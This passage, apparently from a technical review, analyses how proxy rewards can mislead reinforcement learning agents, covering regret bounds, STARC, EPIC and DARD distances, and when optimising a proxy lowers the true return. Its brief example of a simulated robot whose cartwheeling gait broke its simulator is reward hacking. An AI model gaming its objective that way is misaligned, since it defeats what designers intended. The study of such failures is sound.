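Both statements become correct if one counts the dimension of the space spanned by the differences between the occupancy measures in the set, and requires it to be at least 2 in the first result. For the kite, this dimension is 2. The paper's count is one too high for the same reason that the span of Ω has one more dimension than D.

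Some infinite sets also allow simplifications. One example is MM together with every point on the side of the kite from SS to SM. R0 gives the whole side a return of 0, so it still simplifies (0,4,1,0) on this set. But adding the mixtures of SM and MM creates reversals. For example, a mixture with a 10% share of MM has a higher return than SS under R0 (0.1 against 0) but a lower one under (0,4,1,0) (0.4 against 1).

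### How much a reversal can cost

Since reversals are unavoidable over all policies, a useful comparison measures how large they can be. Let R₁ be the true reward and R₂ the proxy. Suppose an agent goes from a policy π₁ to a policy π₂ whose proxy return is at least as high. The normalised regret is the true return lost, J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂), divided by the range of true returns, max J₁ − min J₁. A value of 1 means the agent went from the best policy to the worst under the true reward.

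Assume that θ ≤ 90°, and let u₁ and u₂ be the projected rewards rescaled to length 1. Then

u₁ = cos θ · u₂ + sin θ · e,

where e is a unit vector in D perpendicular to u₂. Let d = η₁ − η₂ be the difference between the two occupancy measures. The proxy ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, so d · u₂ ≤ 0, and therefore

d · u₁ = cos θ (d · u₂) + sin θ (d · e) ≤ |d| sin θ.

The length of d is at most the diameter of Ω, the largest distance between two of its points. The true return lost is |r₁| (d · u₁), so it is at most |r₁| · diameter · sin θ. The range of true returns is |r₁| times the width of Ω in the direction of r₁, and this is at least |r₁| times the minimum width of Ω over all directions in D. Dividing gives

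normalised regret ≤ (diameter of Ω / minimum width of Ω) · sin θ.

For a lower bound, suppose that Ω contains a ball of diameter b within its affine hull. Choose two opposite points of the ball so that the line between them lies in the plane of r₁ and r₂ and is perpendicular to r₂. The two policies tie under the proxy, but their true returns differ by |r₁| b sin θ. The range of true returns is at most |r₁| times the diameter of Ω, so some pair of policies has

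normalised regret ≥ (b / diameter of Ω) · sin θ.

The kite's diameter is √5 ≈ 2.24, the distance between SM and MS. Its minimum width is 1.79, measured at right angles to the side from MM to MS, and the largest circle that fits inside it has diameter 1.44. The worst-case regret therefore lies between 0.65 sin θ and 1.25 sin θ, and never exceeds 1.

| Proxy | sin θ | Lower bound | Worst-case regret | Upper bound |
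|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,4,1,0) | 0.377 | 0.24 | 0.375 | 0.47 |
| (0,2,1,0) | 0.667 | 0.43 | 0.667 | 0.83 |
| (0,1,1,0) | 0.913 | 0.59 | 1 | 1 |

The exact worst case is the largest difference in true return between policies that tie under the proxy. The gap between the highest and lowest true return at a given proxy return changes linearly between corners, so the largest gap occurs at the proxy return of some corner. Under (0,4,1,0), the policies SM, SS, MS and MM have returns 0, 1, 3.5 and 4. At a proxy return of 3.5, the lowest true return is 0.5, at MS, and the highest is 7/8, at a mixture of 7/8 MM and 1/8 SM, so the gap is 3/8. The only other candidate is a proxy return of 1, where the gap is 1/4. So the proxy has the right optimum and ranks the deterministic policies almost perfectly, but an agent can still lose 3/8 of the range of true returns without lowering its proxy return.

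With (0,1,1,0), SS and MM both have a proxy return of 1, although their true returns are 0 and 1, so the regret is 1, the whole range of true returns. No proxy at a smaller angle to R0 has a regret of 1, because that requires the best policy to do no better on the proxy than one of the worst policies, which first happens at 65.9°. The upper bound reaches 1 at 53.3°, so between these two angles it overstates the worst-case regret.

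### Soundness, completeness and uniqueness

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove a more general version of these bounds in *STARC*. A STARC metric removes the part of each reward that shaping and redistribution can change, rescales the rest, and measures the distance between the results. There are many ways to choose the rescaling and the distance, and these choices affect how easy the metric is to compute. Karwowski and colleagues point out that the projected angle is a STARC metric.

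Write m(R₁, R₂) for the distance between two rewards. The distance is sound if there is a constant U such that

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · m(R₁, R₂)

for all rewards and all pairs of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁). It is complete if there is a constant L > 0 such that, for any two rewards, some such pair loses at least L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · m(R₁, R₂). (Completeness also requires two trivial rewards to be at distance 0.) Soundness means that rewards at a small distance cannot lead to a large loss. Completeness means that rewards at a large distance can always lead to a large loss, so the distance never raises a false alarm about the worst case. The theorems say that every STARC metric is both sound and complete.

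For the projected angle in radians, the bounds above give both properties with explicit constants. Since sin θ ≤ θ, U can be the diameter of Ω divided by its minimum width. For angles up to 90°, sin θ is at least 2θ/π. For larger angles, the two ends of the ball's diameter parallel to r₁ give a regret of at least b divided by the diameter of Ω. The constant L = b / (π · diameter of Ω) therefore works for every angle. The paper's completeness proof also uses a ball inside Ω and a pair of policies that tie under the proxy. Its constants come partly from the fact that any two norms on a finite-dimensional space are within constant factors of each other, which shows that suitable constants exist but doesn't give convenient values.

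Any two sound and complete distances m and m′ differ by at most constant factors in a given environment. Because m is complete, L · m is at most the worst-case normalised regret, and because m′ is sound, that regret is at most U′ · m′. So m ≤ (U′/L) · m′, and swapping m and m′ gives the corresponding bound in the other direction. Neither of the older measures, EPIC and DARD, is both sound and complete.

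In their 2024 article on inverse reinforcement learning, Skalse and Abate ask whether a slight error in the model of a demonstrator can cause a large error in the inferred reward. The answer to such a question does not depend on the choice of STARC metric, because if the error in the reward tends to zero under one, it does so under all of them.

Worst-case regret cannot replace these distances directly, because it is not symmetric. If R0 is the true reward and (0,2,1,0) the proxy, the worst-case regret is 2/3 of the range. If the two swap roles, it is 3/5, while the angle is 41.8° in both cases.

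### The constants depend on the environment

The angle depends on the transition probabilities and the discount factor, but not on the starting distribution, as long as every state is reachable. The regret bounds also depend on the shape of Ω, which the starting distribution can change.

When the discount factor in the two-state environment is 0, only the first action counts. Suppose the true reward is (0, 0, 0, 1) and the proxy is (0, 0.02, 0, 1), which are 1.1° apart. If the agent is equally likely to start in either state, the worst-case regret is 2% of the range. If it starts in state 2 only one time in a hundred, the policy that moves only in state 1 has a higher proxy return (0.0198) than the policy that moves only in state 2 (0.01), although the first is among the worst policies under the true reward and the second is among the best. The worst-case regret rises to 100%, while the angle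 stays the same. Ω has become a thin rectangle about 99 times as long as it is wide, and the true reward points along its short side.

Thin shapes also arise in large environments where every state is equally common. Suppose an agent starts in one of 100 equally likely states, chooses between two actions, and stops. The true reward is 1 for the first action in state 1 and 0 otherwise. The proxy differs only by giving 1/99 for the first action in each of the other 99 states. The angle is only 5.7°. But the 99 errors of 1/99 add up to 1, so a policy that takes the first action only in state 1 earns the same proxy reward as a policy that takes it everywhere except state 1. Under the true reward, the first policy is among the best and the second is among the worst.

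In this environment Ω is a cube with 100 dimensions, whose diagonal is 10 times as long as its sides. The upper bound is 10 sin θ, which the example attains, and the lower bound is 0.1 sin θ. These bounds therefore allow a proxy at 5° from the true reward to have a worst-case regret anywhere from under 1% to 87% of the range. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues infer from uniqueness that one should not expect to improve much on STARC metrics. This is true up to constant factors, but those factors can be large enough to affect whether a proxy is acceptable. A designer who knows the true reward's likely direction can tighten the upper bound by using the width of Ω in that direction instead of its minimum width.

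### Whether the worst case is too strict a standard

An agent may never encounter the pair of policies that gives a loss of 3/8 under the proxy (0,4,1,0). If it trains on this proxy until it finds the optimum, it will end at MM and lose no true return. The proxy's optimal policy in the 100-state example also earns the full true return, by taking the first action in every state. Skalse, Howe and colleagues call their definition of hackability "strict, arguably too strict", and Skalse, Motwani and colleagues say that a weaker notion of regret might allow more permissive metrics.

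The main complaint about hackability is that it treats the two members of a reversed pair alike. Behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return is usually no threat, because an agent that optimises the proxy is unlikely to find it. For example, Skalse, Howe and colleagues say that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. But they point out that such behaviour is a concern when it is simple, because the agent might find it early in training. The agent would then do well by the true reward, and its designers would come to trust the proxy before further optimisation lowered the true return.

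The argument for considering every pair of policies is that nobody can predict well which policies an agent will move through during training. Learning algorithms often stop at policies that are far from optimal, and a better algorithm can then change the behaviour abruptly. Skalse, Howe and colleagues cite a study of a simulated running robot, the Half-Cheetah, in which better-tuned training led to a cartwheeling gait that broke the simulator. A guarantee for all pairs holds whichever policies the agent moves between.

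Knowing where training starts reduces the worst-case loss. Suppose that the agent begins with the uniform policy, which has a true return of 0.5, and that its final proxy return is at least as high as its initial one. Under (0,4,1,0) its true return can then fall by at most 0.2, compared with 0.375 for an arbitrary pair of policies. Under (0,2,1,0) the figures are 0.33 and 0.67, and under (0,1,1,0) they are 0.5 and 1. The maximum loss is roughly half as large in each case, without any assumption about the path training takes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues suggest two other relaxations. One ignores reversals in which the loss is below some threshold ε, and the other measures the share of policies that the proxy puts in the wrong order. The second needs a probability distribution over the policies that training might visit, and θ/π is the share under one convenient but unrealistic distribution.

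A more drastic option is to judge a proxy only by its optimal policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses such a definition, from Laidlaw and colleagues. A proxy that is correlated with the true reward relative to a reference policy is hackable if its optimal policy has a lower true return than the reference policy. With the uniform policy as the reference, (0,1,1,0) is not hackable, because its optimum MS also has a true return of 0.5. The proxy (1,1,0,0) is hackable, because its optimum SM has a true return of 0.

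This standard is closer to what a designer wants to know, but it assumes that the agent will reach the optimum, and its result can change suddenly when the proxy changes slightly. With R0 as the true reward, the optimum of (0, 3.1, 1, 0) is MM, which loses nothing, while that of (0, 2.9, 1, 0) is MS, which loses half the range. A designer who learned the reward from data may well not know which of the two they had. The two proxies' angles from R0 are 28.3° and 30.1°, and their worst-case regrets are 0.48 and 0.51, so both measures correctly show that the proxies are almost equally risky.

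## Computing reward distances, and choosing among the available measures

Computing the projected angle requires a full list of states and transition probabilities, which designers have only for small environments. In larger ones, they must estimate a distance from samples, and researchers have proposed several ways to do this.

### The three steps of a STARC metric

Skalse and colleagues define a STARC (standardised reward comparison) metric by three steps.

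1. Canonicalise: apply a linear map that changes a reward only by potential shaping and next-state redistribution, and that gives two rewards the same output exactly when they differ only in these ways.
2. Normalise: divide the output by its size, unless it is zero.
3. Take the distance between the two results.

Any norm can serve as the size. The usual choices are L1 (the sum of the absolute entries), L2 (the ordinary length) and L∞ (the largest absolute entry). The range of returns, max J − min J, is also a norm on canonicalised rewards. The last step can use any norm, or any metric, such as the angle, that stays within constant factors of a norm.

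These choices put distances on different scales. If we project R0 and (0,1,1,0) exactly, the distance between them is 1.09 with L2 in both remaining steps, 1.00 with L1 in both, and 0.55 if we divide by the range of returns and then use L2. A reported distance is hard to interpret unless the norms are reported with it.

### Value-Adjusted Levelling

Exact projection is the canonicalisation that leaves the shortest vector. Value-Adjusted Levelling is easier to estimate. It takes any fixed policy π and turns R into

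R(s,a) − Vπ(s) + γ Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s,a) Vπ(s′),

where Vπ(s) is the expected return of π from state s. The last two terms are the expected value of a shaping reward with potential Vπ. If someone has already shaped R with a potential Φ, then Vπ(s) is lower by Φ(s), and levelling cancels the shaping.

The first and third terms add up to Qπ(s,a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following π. The levelled reward is therefore Qπ(s,a) − Vπ(s), the advantage function of π. Shaping with Vπ subtracts μ · Vπ = J(π) from every policy's return, so a policy's return under the levelled reward is its original return minus that of π.

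In the two-state example, the uniform policy has values (0.75, 0.25) under R0 and (1, 1) under (0,1,1,0). The table compares levelling with exact projection.

| Canonicalisation | R0 | (0,1,1,0) | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 45° |
| Exact projection | (−0.4, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2) | (−0.6, 0.2, 0.6, −0.2) | 65.9° |
| Levelling, uniform policy | (−0.375, 0.375, −0.125, 0.125) | (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 63.4° |
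| Levelling, SS | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0, −2) | 45° |
| Levelling, MM | (−0.67, 0, −0.33, 0) | (−0.67, 0, 0.67, 0) | 71.6° |
| Levelling, MS | (−0.5, 0, 0, 0.5) | (−1, 0, 0, −1) | 90° |

The uniform policy gives an angle close to the exact one, but deterministic policies can give angles that are far off. A levelled reward averages to zero in each state under π, so the levelled rewards for each policy lie in a different plane, usually tilted relative to D. All these versions are sound and complete, with different constants. Comparisons of several proxies by levelling should therefore use the same π throughout, preferably one that gives every action a nonzero probability.

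In a large environment, a neural network can learn Vπ from the agent's experience while π stays fixed, and sampled next states can replace the sum over s′, so the transition probabilities need not be known. However, each reward needs its own value function. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* objects that this defeats much of the purpose of direct comparison, because evaluating a policy can take about as much work as learning one. The objection has some force when a designer has many rewards to screen, although evaluating a fixed policy avoids the search for a better one.

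Skalse and colleagues suggest computing Vπ in a different, easier environment to save effort. This still removes shaping, but it doesn't generally remove redistribution, which depends on the transition probabilities.

### EPIC

The oldest of these measures is EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020. It replaces the value function with a one-step average. Choose a distribution over states and one over actions, and let m(s) be the average of R(s,A,S′) when the action A and the next state S′ are drawn independently from them. The canonical reward is

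R(s,a,s′) − m(s) + γ m(s′) − γ m̄,

where m̄ is the average of m(s) over states. This removes potential shaping. EPIC then draws transitions from a coverage distribution and computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. The distance is √((1−ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

The next state S′ does not depend on the action here, so EPIC uses the rewards of transitions that may be impossible. In the two-state example, the correlation between R0 and (0,1,1,0) corresponds to an angle of 48.2° when the distributions are uniform over all eight combinations of state, action and next state. If the coverage distribution contains only the four possible transitions, the angle is 63.4°, the same as for levelling with the uniform policy. This match is specific to the example, where the uniform policy makes the next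 state uniformly random, so Vπ(s) and m(s) differ only by a constant.

EPIC does not remove next-state redistribution, which is Skalse and colleagues' main objection to it. For example, R0 and −R0 rank all policies in opposite orders and have an EPIC distance of 1. Suppose both also give a reward of 100 for choosing to stay in state 1 but ending up in state 2, which never happens. No return changes, but the EPIC distance over all eight combinations falls to 0.01. Leaving impossible transitions out of the coverage distribution only raises the distance to 0.02, because m(1) still includes the 100.

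EPIC is therefore not sound in the sense defined earlier. Gleave and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret between optimal policies, but it is proportional to the length of the reward vector, which redistribution can increase without changing any return. Skalse and colleagues argue that a loss should be compared with the range of returns instead. The bound is also very loose. With 32 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and uniform coverage, it can multiply the distance by 1.3 million times the length of the reward vector.

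EPIC isn't complete either. It can give a positive distance to two rewards that rank policies identically under all transition probabilities, such as the earlier pair in which one action's rewards for two next states are swapped.

EPIC is useful because it doesn't require the transition probabilities, so it can compare rewards before anyone knows where the agent will operate. Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards on a 3 × 3 grid with a penalised "cliff". The same policy is optimal for both if every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, one reward favours a longer route away from the cliff and the other does not. A test in the environment without slipping would find no difference between the rewards, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.27.

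Four learned rewards were also tested in a maze and in a version with the wall moved. In both mazes, policies trained on the two rewards within 0.07 of the true reward did about as well as policies trained on the true reward itself. Policies trained on the other two, at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, did poorly in both.

Skalse and colleagues reply that a designer can compute a STARC metric with the transitions of the new environment. This answers the objection when the new environment is available for sampling, but not when it is unknown. On the other hand, completeness is impossible for a measure that ignores the environment. Gleave and colleagues point out that if the next state is always random, all policies have the same return, so the regret is zero however different the rewards are. (Their example assumes that the reward does not favour particular actions.)

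### DARD

Impossible transitions cause a further problem when the reward is a neural network trained on data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The network's training data contains nothing similar, so its output for that transition is likely to be arbitrary. EPIC would include such outputs in its averages.

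Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws next states from a model of the environment. The transformed reward is

R(s,a,s′) + E[ γR(s′,A,S″) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S′,A,S″) ],

where S′ is a successor of s and S″ is a successor of s′. The distance is again a Pearson distance. Like EPIC, DARD removes shaping but not redistribution. In two simulated tasks, one with several navigating agents and one with a robot arm, Wulfe and colleagues found that it reflected the similarity of learned rewards better than EPIC did.

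The last term goes from S′ to S″, but S″ follows s′ rather than S′, so this transition can be impossible. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the learned rewards in their experiments were not very sensitive to it. Skalse and colleagues give a three-state counterexample in which it matters. The agent moves through the states in a fixed cycle whichever action it takes. Two rewards are both 0 on every possible transition. On impossible transitions, the first is 1 for action a₁ and 0 for a₂, and the second is the reverse. All policies are equally good under both rewards, yet the DARD distance between them is positive.

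This counterexample depends on a coverage distribution that includes impossible transitions. The definition by Wulfe and colleagues allows a distribution with only possible transitions, which makes both transformed rewards zero everywhere and leaves their correlation undefined. But the problem can return when actions affect the next state. In the two-state example, transforming the reward for moving from state 1 to state 2 uses the reward for an impossible transition, choosing to stay in state 1 but ending up in state 2.

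Skalse and colleagues also object that the last term depends on both s and s′ in a way that no potential can, so the transformed reward might rank policies differently from the original. They add that applying the transformation twice can give a different result from applying it once. Nobody had proved a regret bound for DARD when they wrote.

### Correlation with regret in random environments

The *STARC* paper compares 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards. Skalse and colleagues generated 192 random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, and drew 16 pairs of random rewards in each. Random rewards in so many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so they moved from the first reward of each pair to the second in 16 evenly spaced steps and compared the first reward with the one at each step.

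For each comparison, they found the optimal policy for each reward and calculated how much return each reward loses under the other's policy, as a share of that reward's range. The regret is the average of the two losses. It is one of the 223 measures, and each of the other 222 combines a canonicalisation, a normalisation and a distance.

| Canonicalisation | Correlation with regret, L2 norms | Correlation with regret, best norms |
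|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 |
| Levelling without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.876 |
| Levelling | 0.856 | 0.873 |

With L2 norms, which the original versions of EPIC and DARD use, levelling has a clear advantage. Using L1 norms raises levelling's correlation from 0.856 to 0.873. The advantage shrinks when every method uses its best norms, although picking the best of up to 42 combinations after seeing the results makes every method look better than it is. For EPIC, DARD and the incomplete form of levelling, the best norms weight each transition by its probability, so impossible transitions don't affect the final comparison. Much of the benefit of removing redistribution may therefore come from ignoring transitions that rarely or never happen.

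Levelling is also less sensitive than EPIC to the choice of norm. Its correlation is at least 0.70 for every pair of norms, while EPIC's drops to 0.05 for one pair. Without normalisation, however, levelling's correlation is at most 0.17.

The experiment measures regret only between optimal policies, whereas the soundness and completeness theorems concern the worst pair of policies, so a measure could do well on one and badly on the other. Skalse and colleagues also left out exact projection, which they think takes too much computation. This is surprising for L2, since projecting a reward in these environments requires solving 32 linear equations. It is unknown whether exact projection would have done better than levelling.

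### Estimates from samples

Skalse and colleagues also tried levelling in Reacher, a simulated robot arm with a continuous 11-dimensional state and a continuous 2-dimensional action. They used a neural network to estimate the value function of the uniform policy, and estimated the L2 norms from random samples instead of computing the sums. They compared the true reward with four others.

| Reward | Estimated distance | Exact distance |
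|---|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.897 | 0 |
| True reward plus a weaker second target | 1.257 | not known |
| Random reward | 1.378 | about 1.41 expected |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.706 | 2 |

The order is as expected, but a reward equivalent to the true one appears at an angle of 53° from it. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimate sums absolute values, which makes all noise positive. That would explain why the first distance is too large, but not why the last is too small.

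Independent errors in the two canonicalised rewards would explain both. These errors add length to the two vectors in unrelated directions, which pulls the measured angle towards 90° whether the true angle is smaller or larger. If noise made up 40% of the squared length of each vector, two equivalent rewards would have an estimated cosine of 0.6 and a distance of 0.89. Taking more samples in the final step would not remove this error if it came from badly trained value functions.

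These estimates can rank proxies if the noise is similar for all of them, but they are unsuitable for a regret bound. An angle of 53° would suggest a serious disagreement where there is none. The error is more dangerous for strongly opposed rewards, because it makes them look less opposed than they are.

EPIC needs no value function, and its sampling error can be much smaller. Gleave and colleagues estimated distances below 0.001 between equivalent rewards for an agent that moves along a line. A quick version that used 4,096 samples for each average made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, and its 95% confidence intervals were no wider than about 0.023. Training policies for the same rewards would have taken over four hours.

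However, a distance estimate can have a narrow confidence interval and still mislead if the samples are poorly chosen. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage that equals the true reward except near one spot far from the goal, where it is higher than at the goal. With samples from a random policy, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017, smaller than that of any learned reward they tested. With samples from an expert, it was 0.00005. But agents trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward. Only samples from a mixture of the random and expert policies, which often got round the wall and then strayed from the goal, revealed the problem, with a distance of 0.397.

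Even a good policy may leave most transitions unsampled. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* argues that such gaps distort the averages in EPIC and DARD. It proposes the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, which adds further averages to the canonicalisation, and reports that the new measure was better at grouping rewards inferred from the same agent. The measure may suit a fixed set of recordings, but success at grouping agents doesn't show that it predicts regret.

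### Reward distances in recent work

Researchers now use EPIC to evaluate learned rewards in robotics. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) compares its method with three others on four simulated manipulation tasks, using data the methods had not seen in training. The new method's rewards have distances of 0.47 to 0.54 from the hand-written rewards, compared with 0.56 to 0.71 for the other methods. The new method is better on every task, but its distances correspond to correlations of only 0.42 to 0.56. One of the older methods has a distance of about 0.71 on every task, which means its rewards have essentially no correlation with the hand-written ones.

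EPIC can also measure how much a reward changes between versions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tests systems in which a language model writes a reward function and revises it after seeing how a policy trained on it behaves. Successive revisions brought diminishing returns, probably because most of the rewards are weighted sums and later revisions mainly adjust the weights. The paper cites an analysis of EPIC distances as further evidence for this explanation.

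The same paper found that a benchmark's reference reward can be a poor standard. In two tasks where a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. A reward at distance 0 from such a reference would have the same flaw.

### Choosing a measure

| Measure | What it removes | What it needs | Proven regret bounds |
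|---|---|---|---|
| Exact projection | Shaping and redistribution | All transition probabilities | Upper and lower |
| Levelling | Shaping and redistribution | Sampled transitions and a value function for each reward | Upper and lower |
| EPIC | Shaping | Rewards for arbitrary combinations of states | Upper only, relative to the reward's length |
| DARD | Shaping | A model of the transitions | None in the original paper |

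If the environment is small enough to list its states, exact projection is the best choice because it has no sampling error and the regret bounds for the projected angle apply directly. In a larger environment that the agent can sample, levelling with a policy that tries every action keeps the theoretical guarantees if the value functions are accurate. EPIC is more suitable if the transition probabilities may change or there are too many rewards to train a value function for each, but the reward must give sensible values on impossible transitions. If it doesn't, and a good transition model is available, DARD is a reasonable alternative.

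All four measures need a second reward for comparison. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distances mainly for offline evaluation on datasets that contain the true reward. When querying the true reward takes a lot of resources, Gleave and colleagues suggest building one careful approximation of it. If the approximation is within ε of the true reward, a new reward's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the approximation plus ε. Without the true reward or an approximation of it, one can only check whether rewards learned by different methods agree, and they may share the same mistake.

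The Reacher test suggests a way to check any sampled estimate with little computation. One can estimate the distance from a reward to two altered versions of it, one shaped with a random potential and the other with its sign reversed. These distances should be 0 and the maximum respectively, and the estimates' deviation from those values shows how much noise they contain. For levelling, each version needs a separately trained value function, since reusing one would hide the error.

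It is also a bad sign if a distance changes a lot with the random seed or the coverage distribution, or if all the distances are close to the value for unrelated rewards (0.71 for EPIC, 1.41 for levelling with L2 norms). A small distance is suspect when the samples come only from a random policy or only from an expert, because an agent that optimises the proxy will look for high proxy reward in places neither of them visits.

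## Predicting when optimising a proxy lowers the true return

The regret bounds for the projected angle cover every pair of policies, including pairs that no training run would connect. To predict what happens in training, one also needs to know the path that the agent takes through Ω. Karwowski and colleagues use such a path to explain Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. In reinforcement learning, the law predicts that an agent's true return will rise at first and then fall as the agent optimises a proxy harder, a pattern called Goodharting.

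### The path of steepest ascent

At each point, steepest ascent moves the occupancy measure in the feasible direction that raises the proxy return most per unit of distance. If the agent's initial policy gives every action a positive probability, its occupancy measure starts inside Ω, where every direction in D is feasible. Steepest ascent then follows the projected proxy r₁. A step of length ℓ in this direction changes the true return by ℓ |r₀| cos θ, where r₀ is the projected true reward, so the true return rises along this first segment whenever θ is below 90°.

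The segment ends when some entry of η reaches zero, meaning the agent no longer takes some action in some state. Continuing in the same direction would make that entry negative, so the path turns to follow the projection of r₁ onto the boundary it has reached. It turns again at each new boundary and stops when no feasible direction raises the proxy return.

In the two-state example, take R0 = (0,1,0,0) as the true reward and (0,2,1,0) as the proxy, and start from the uniform policy. Both rewards favour moving out of state 1, but the proxy also favours staying in state 2. The first segment of the path ends at (0, 0.75, 0.75, 0.5), where the agent always moves out of state 1. Along it, the proxy return rises from 1.5 to 2.25 and the true return from 0.5 to 0.75. The agent can now adjust only how often it stays in state 2. Staying there earns proxy reward but delays the return to state 1, where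 the agent can earn true reward. The path therefore runs along the side of the kite to MS. On this segment the proxy return rises to 2.5, the last quarter of its total gain, while the true return falls back to its starting value of 0.5.

The true return is guaranteed to rise at first only if the agent starts in the interior of Ω. An agent that starts at MM and optimises the same proxy moves straight along the side to MS, and its true return falls from the first step, even though θ is only 41.8°.

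### Proxy gain slows at every bend

Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path. Suppose the path goes from η₁ to η₂ and then, in a new direction, to η₃. Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be the lengths of the two segments, and g₁ and g₂ their proxy gains per unit of distance. Assume, for contradiction, that g₂ ≥ g₁.

Since Ω is convex, the straight line from η₁ to η₃ also lies in Ω. Moving along it raises the proxy return by g₁ℓ₁ + g₂ℓ₂, the same total as before, but its length is less than ℓ₁ + ℓ₂. Its gain per unit of distance is therefore greater than

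(g₁ℓ₁ + g₂ℓ₂) / (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂),

which is a weighted average of g₁ and g₂ and so at least g₁. But then steepest ascent would have taken the straight line at η₁, because it always picks the direction with the highest gain. So g₂ must be smaller than g₁. With the proxy (0,2,1,0), the gain per unit of distance is 1.22 before the bend and 0.27 after it.

The proof rules out a path that follows a boundary for a while and then turns back to the direction of r₁, because the turn would increase the proxy gain per unit of distance. The proof requires Ω to be convex, so it does not carry over to restricted policy classes.

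### When a bend lowers the true return

At a boundary, the projected proxy splits into two perpendicular parts, r₁ = v + w. The path follows v, and the boundary blocks w. If the path has hit a single side, w points straight out of Ω along that side's normal, the direction perpendicular to the side. Let β be the angle between r₁ and w, and β₀ the angle between r₀ and w. The length of w is |r₁| cos β, so the true return changes in proportion to

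r₀ · v = r₀ · r₁ − r₀ · w = |r₀| |r₁| (cos θ − cos β cos β₀).

The true return therefore falls exactly when

cos θ < cos β cos β₀.

For θ below 90°, this can hold only if cos θ < cos β. Karwowski and colleagues therefore give a simpler condition, that the true return can start to fall only if θ, the angle between the two rewards, is larger than β, the angle between the proxy and the boundary's normal. If the path hits the boundary head-on, β is small, so even a good proxy can lower the true return. If the path only grazes the boundary, β is close to 90° and the path barely changes direction.

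The simpler condition is necessary but not sufficient. The side of the kite from MM to MS has its normal at 53.3°, and R0 points at 24.1°. The proxy (0,4,1,0) points at 46.2°, so β = 7.1° and θ = 22.1°. Although θ is three times as large as β, the true return keeps rising, because both rewards lie on the same side of the normal and so favour MM over MS. The proxy (0,2,1,0) points at 65.9°, on the other side of the normal, and it leads to a fall. If θ exceeds β, some true reward at angle θ from the proxy would fall, but a designer who knows only the angle can't tell whether theirs is the one. (Rules for when to stop training start from this uncertainty.)

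The proxy gain per unit of distance along a boundary is |r₁| sin β, and it shrinks at every bend, so β shrinks too. Karwowski and colleagues conclude that Goodharting becomes more likely the further the agent optimises. Strictly, a smaller β only makes the necessary condition easier to meet, and whether the true return falls still depends on which way each bend turns relative to r₀. If θ is smaller than β on the last segment of the path, where β is smallest, the true return never falls.

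### A family of proxies

The proxies kR0 + (0,1,1,0) = (0, k+1, 1, 0) give more weight to the true reward R0 as k grows, and their angle from R0 shrinks. Starting from the uniform policy, each proxy's path first hits the side between MM and MS at a point where the true return is (7k+8)/(8k+12).

| k | Proxy | Angle from R0 | True return at start | At the boundary | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
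| 0 | (0,1,1,0) | 65.9° | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 1 | (0,2,1,0) | 41.8° | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1.9 | (0,2.9,1,0) | 30.1° | 0.5 | 0.783 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0,3,1,0) | 29.2° | 0.5 | 0.786 | 0.786 |
| 3 | (0,4,1,0) | 22.1° | 0.5 | 0.806 | 1 |

As k rises from 0 towards 2, the proxy improves, but the fall in true return grows from 0.167 to almost 0.286. With a better proxy, the agent reaches the boundary at a higher true return, but its path still ends at MS, so the true return falls further. At k = 2 the proxy is perpendicular to the side, and MM and MS have the same proxy return. Steepest ascent stops where it reaches the side, but an algorithm that drifts among policies with equal proxy return could end anywhere between MS and MM, with a true return between 0.5 and 1. Just above k = 2, the proxy's optimum switches to MM and the fall disappears.

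Improving a proxy therefore does not guarantee that the true return will fall less. Moving from k = 0 to k = 1.9 more than halves the angle and reduces the worst-case regret, but the agent ends up with the same true return and loses more of it during optimisation.

Karwowski and colleagues illustrate their account with another two-state environment and two proxies, R1 and R2, of which only R2 leads to Goodharting. The reward tables in their appendix show that R1 is the midpoint between the true reward and R2, so R2 is at the larger angle from the true reward, which fits their theory. In the text, they mistakenly write that R1 is at the larger angle.

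### The same angle can lead to opposite results

All the proxies in the table lie on the same side of R0 in the plane of the kite. On the other side, the optimum stays at MM up to a much larger angle from R0. The proxy (1,0,0,4) is 70.3° from R0, further than any proxy in the table, but optimising it raises the true return from 0.5 to 0.611 at the boundary and then to 1. The proxy (1,0,0,2.5) is 82.7° from R0, and optimising it raises the true return to only 0.542 before it falls to 0 at SM.

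For a start at the uniform policy, the whole picture is as follows:

- Below 29.2°, no proxy leads to a fall.
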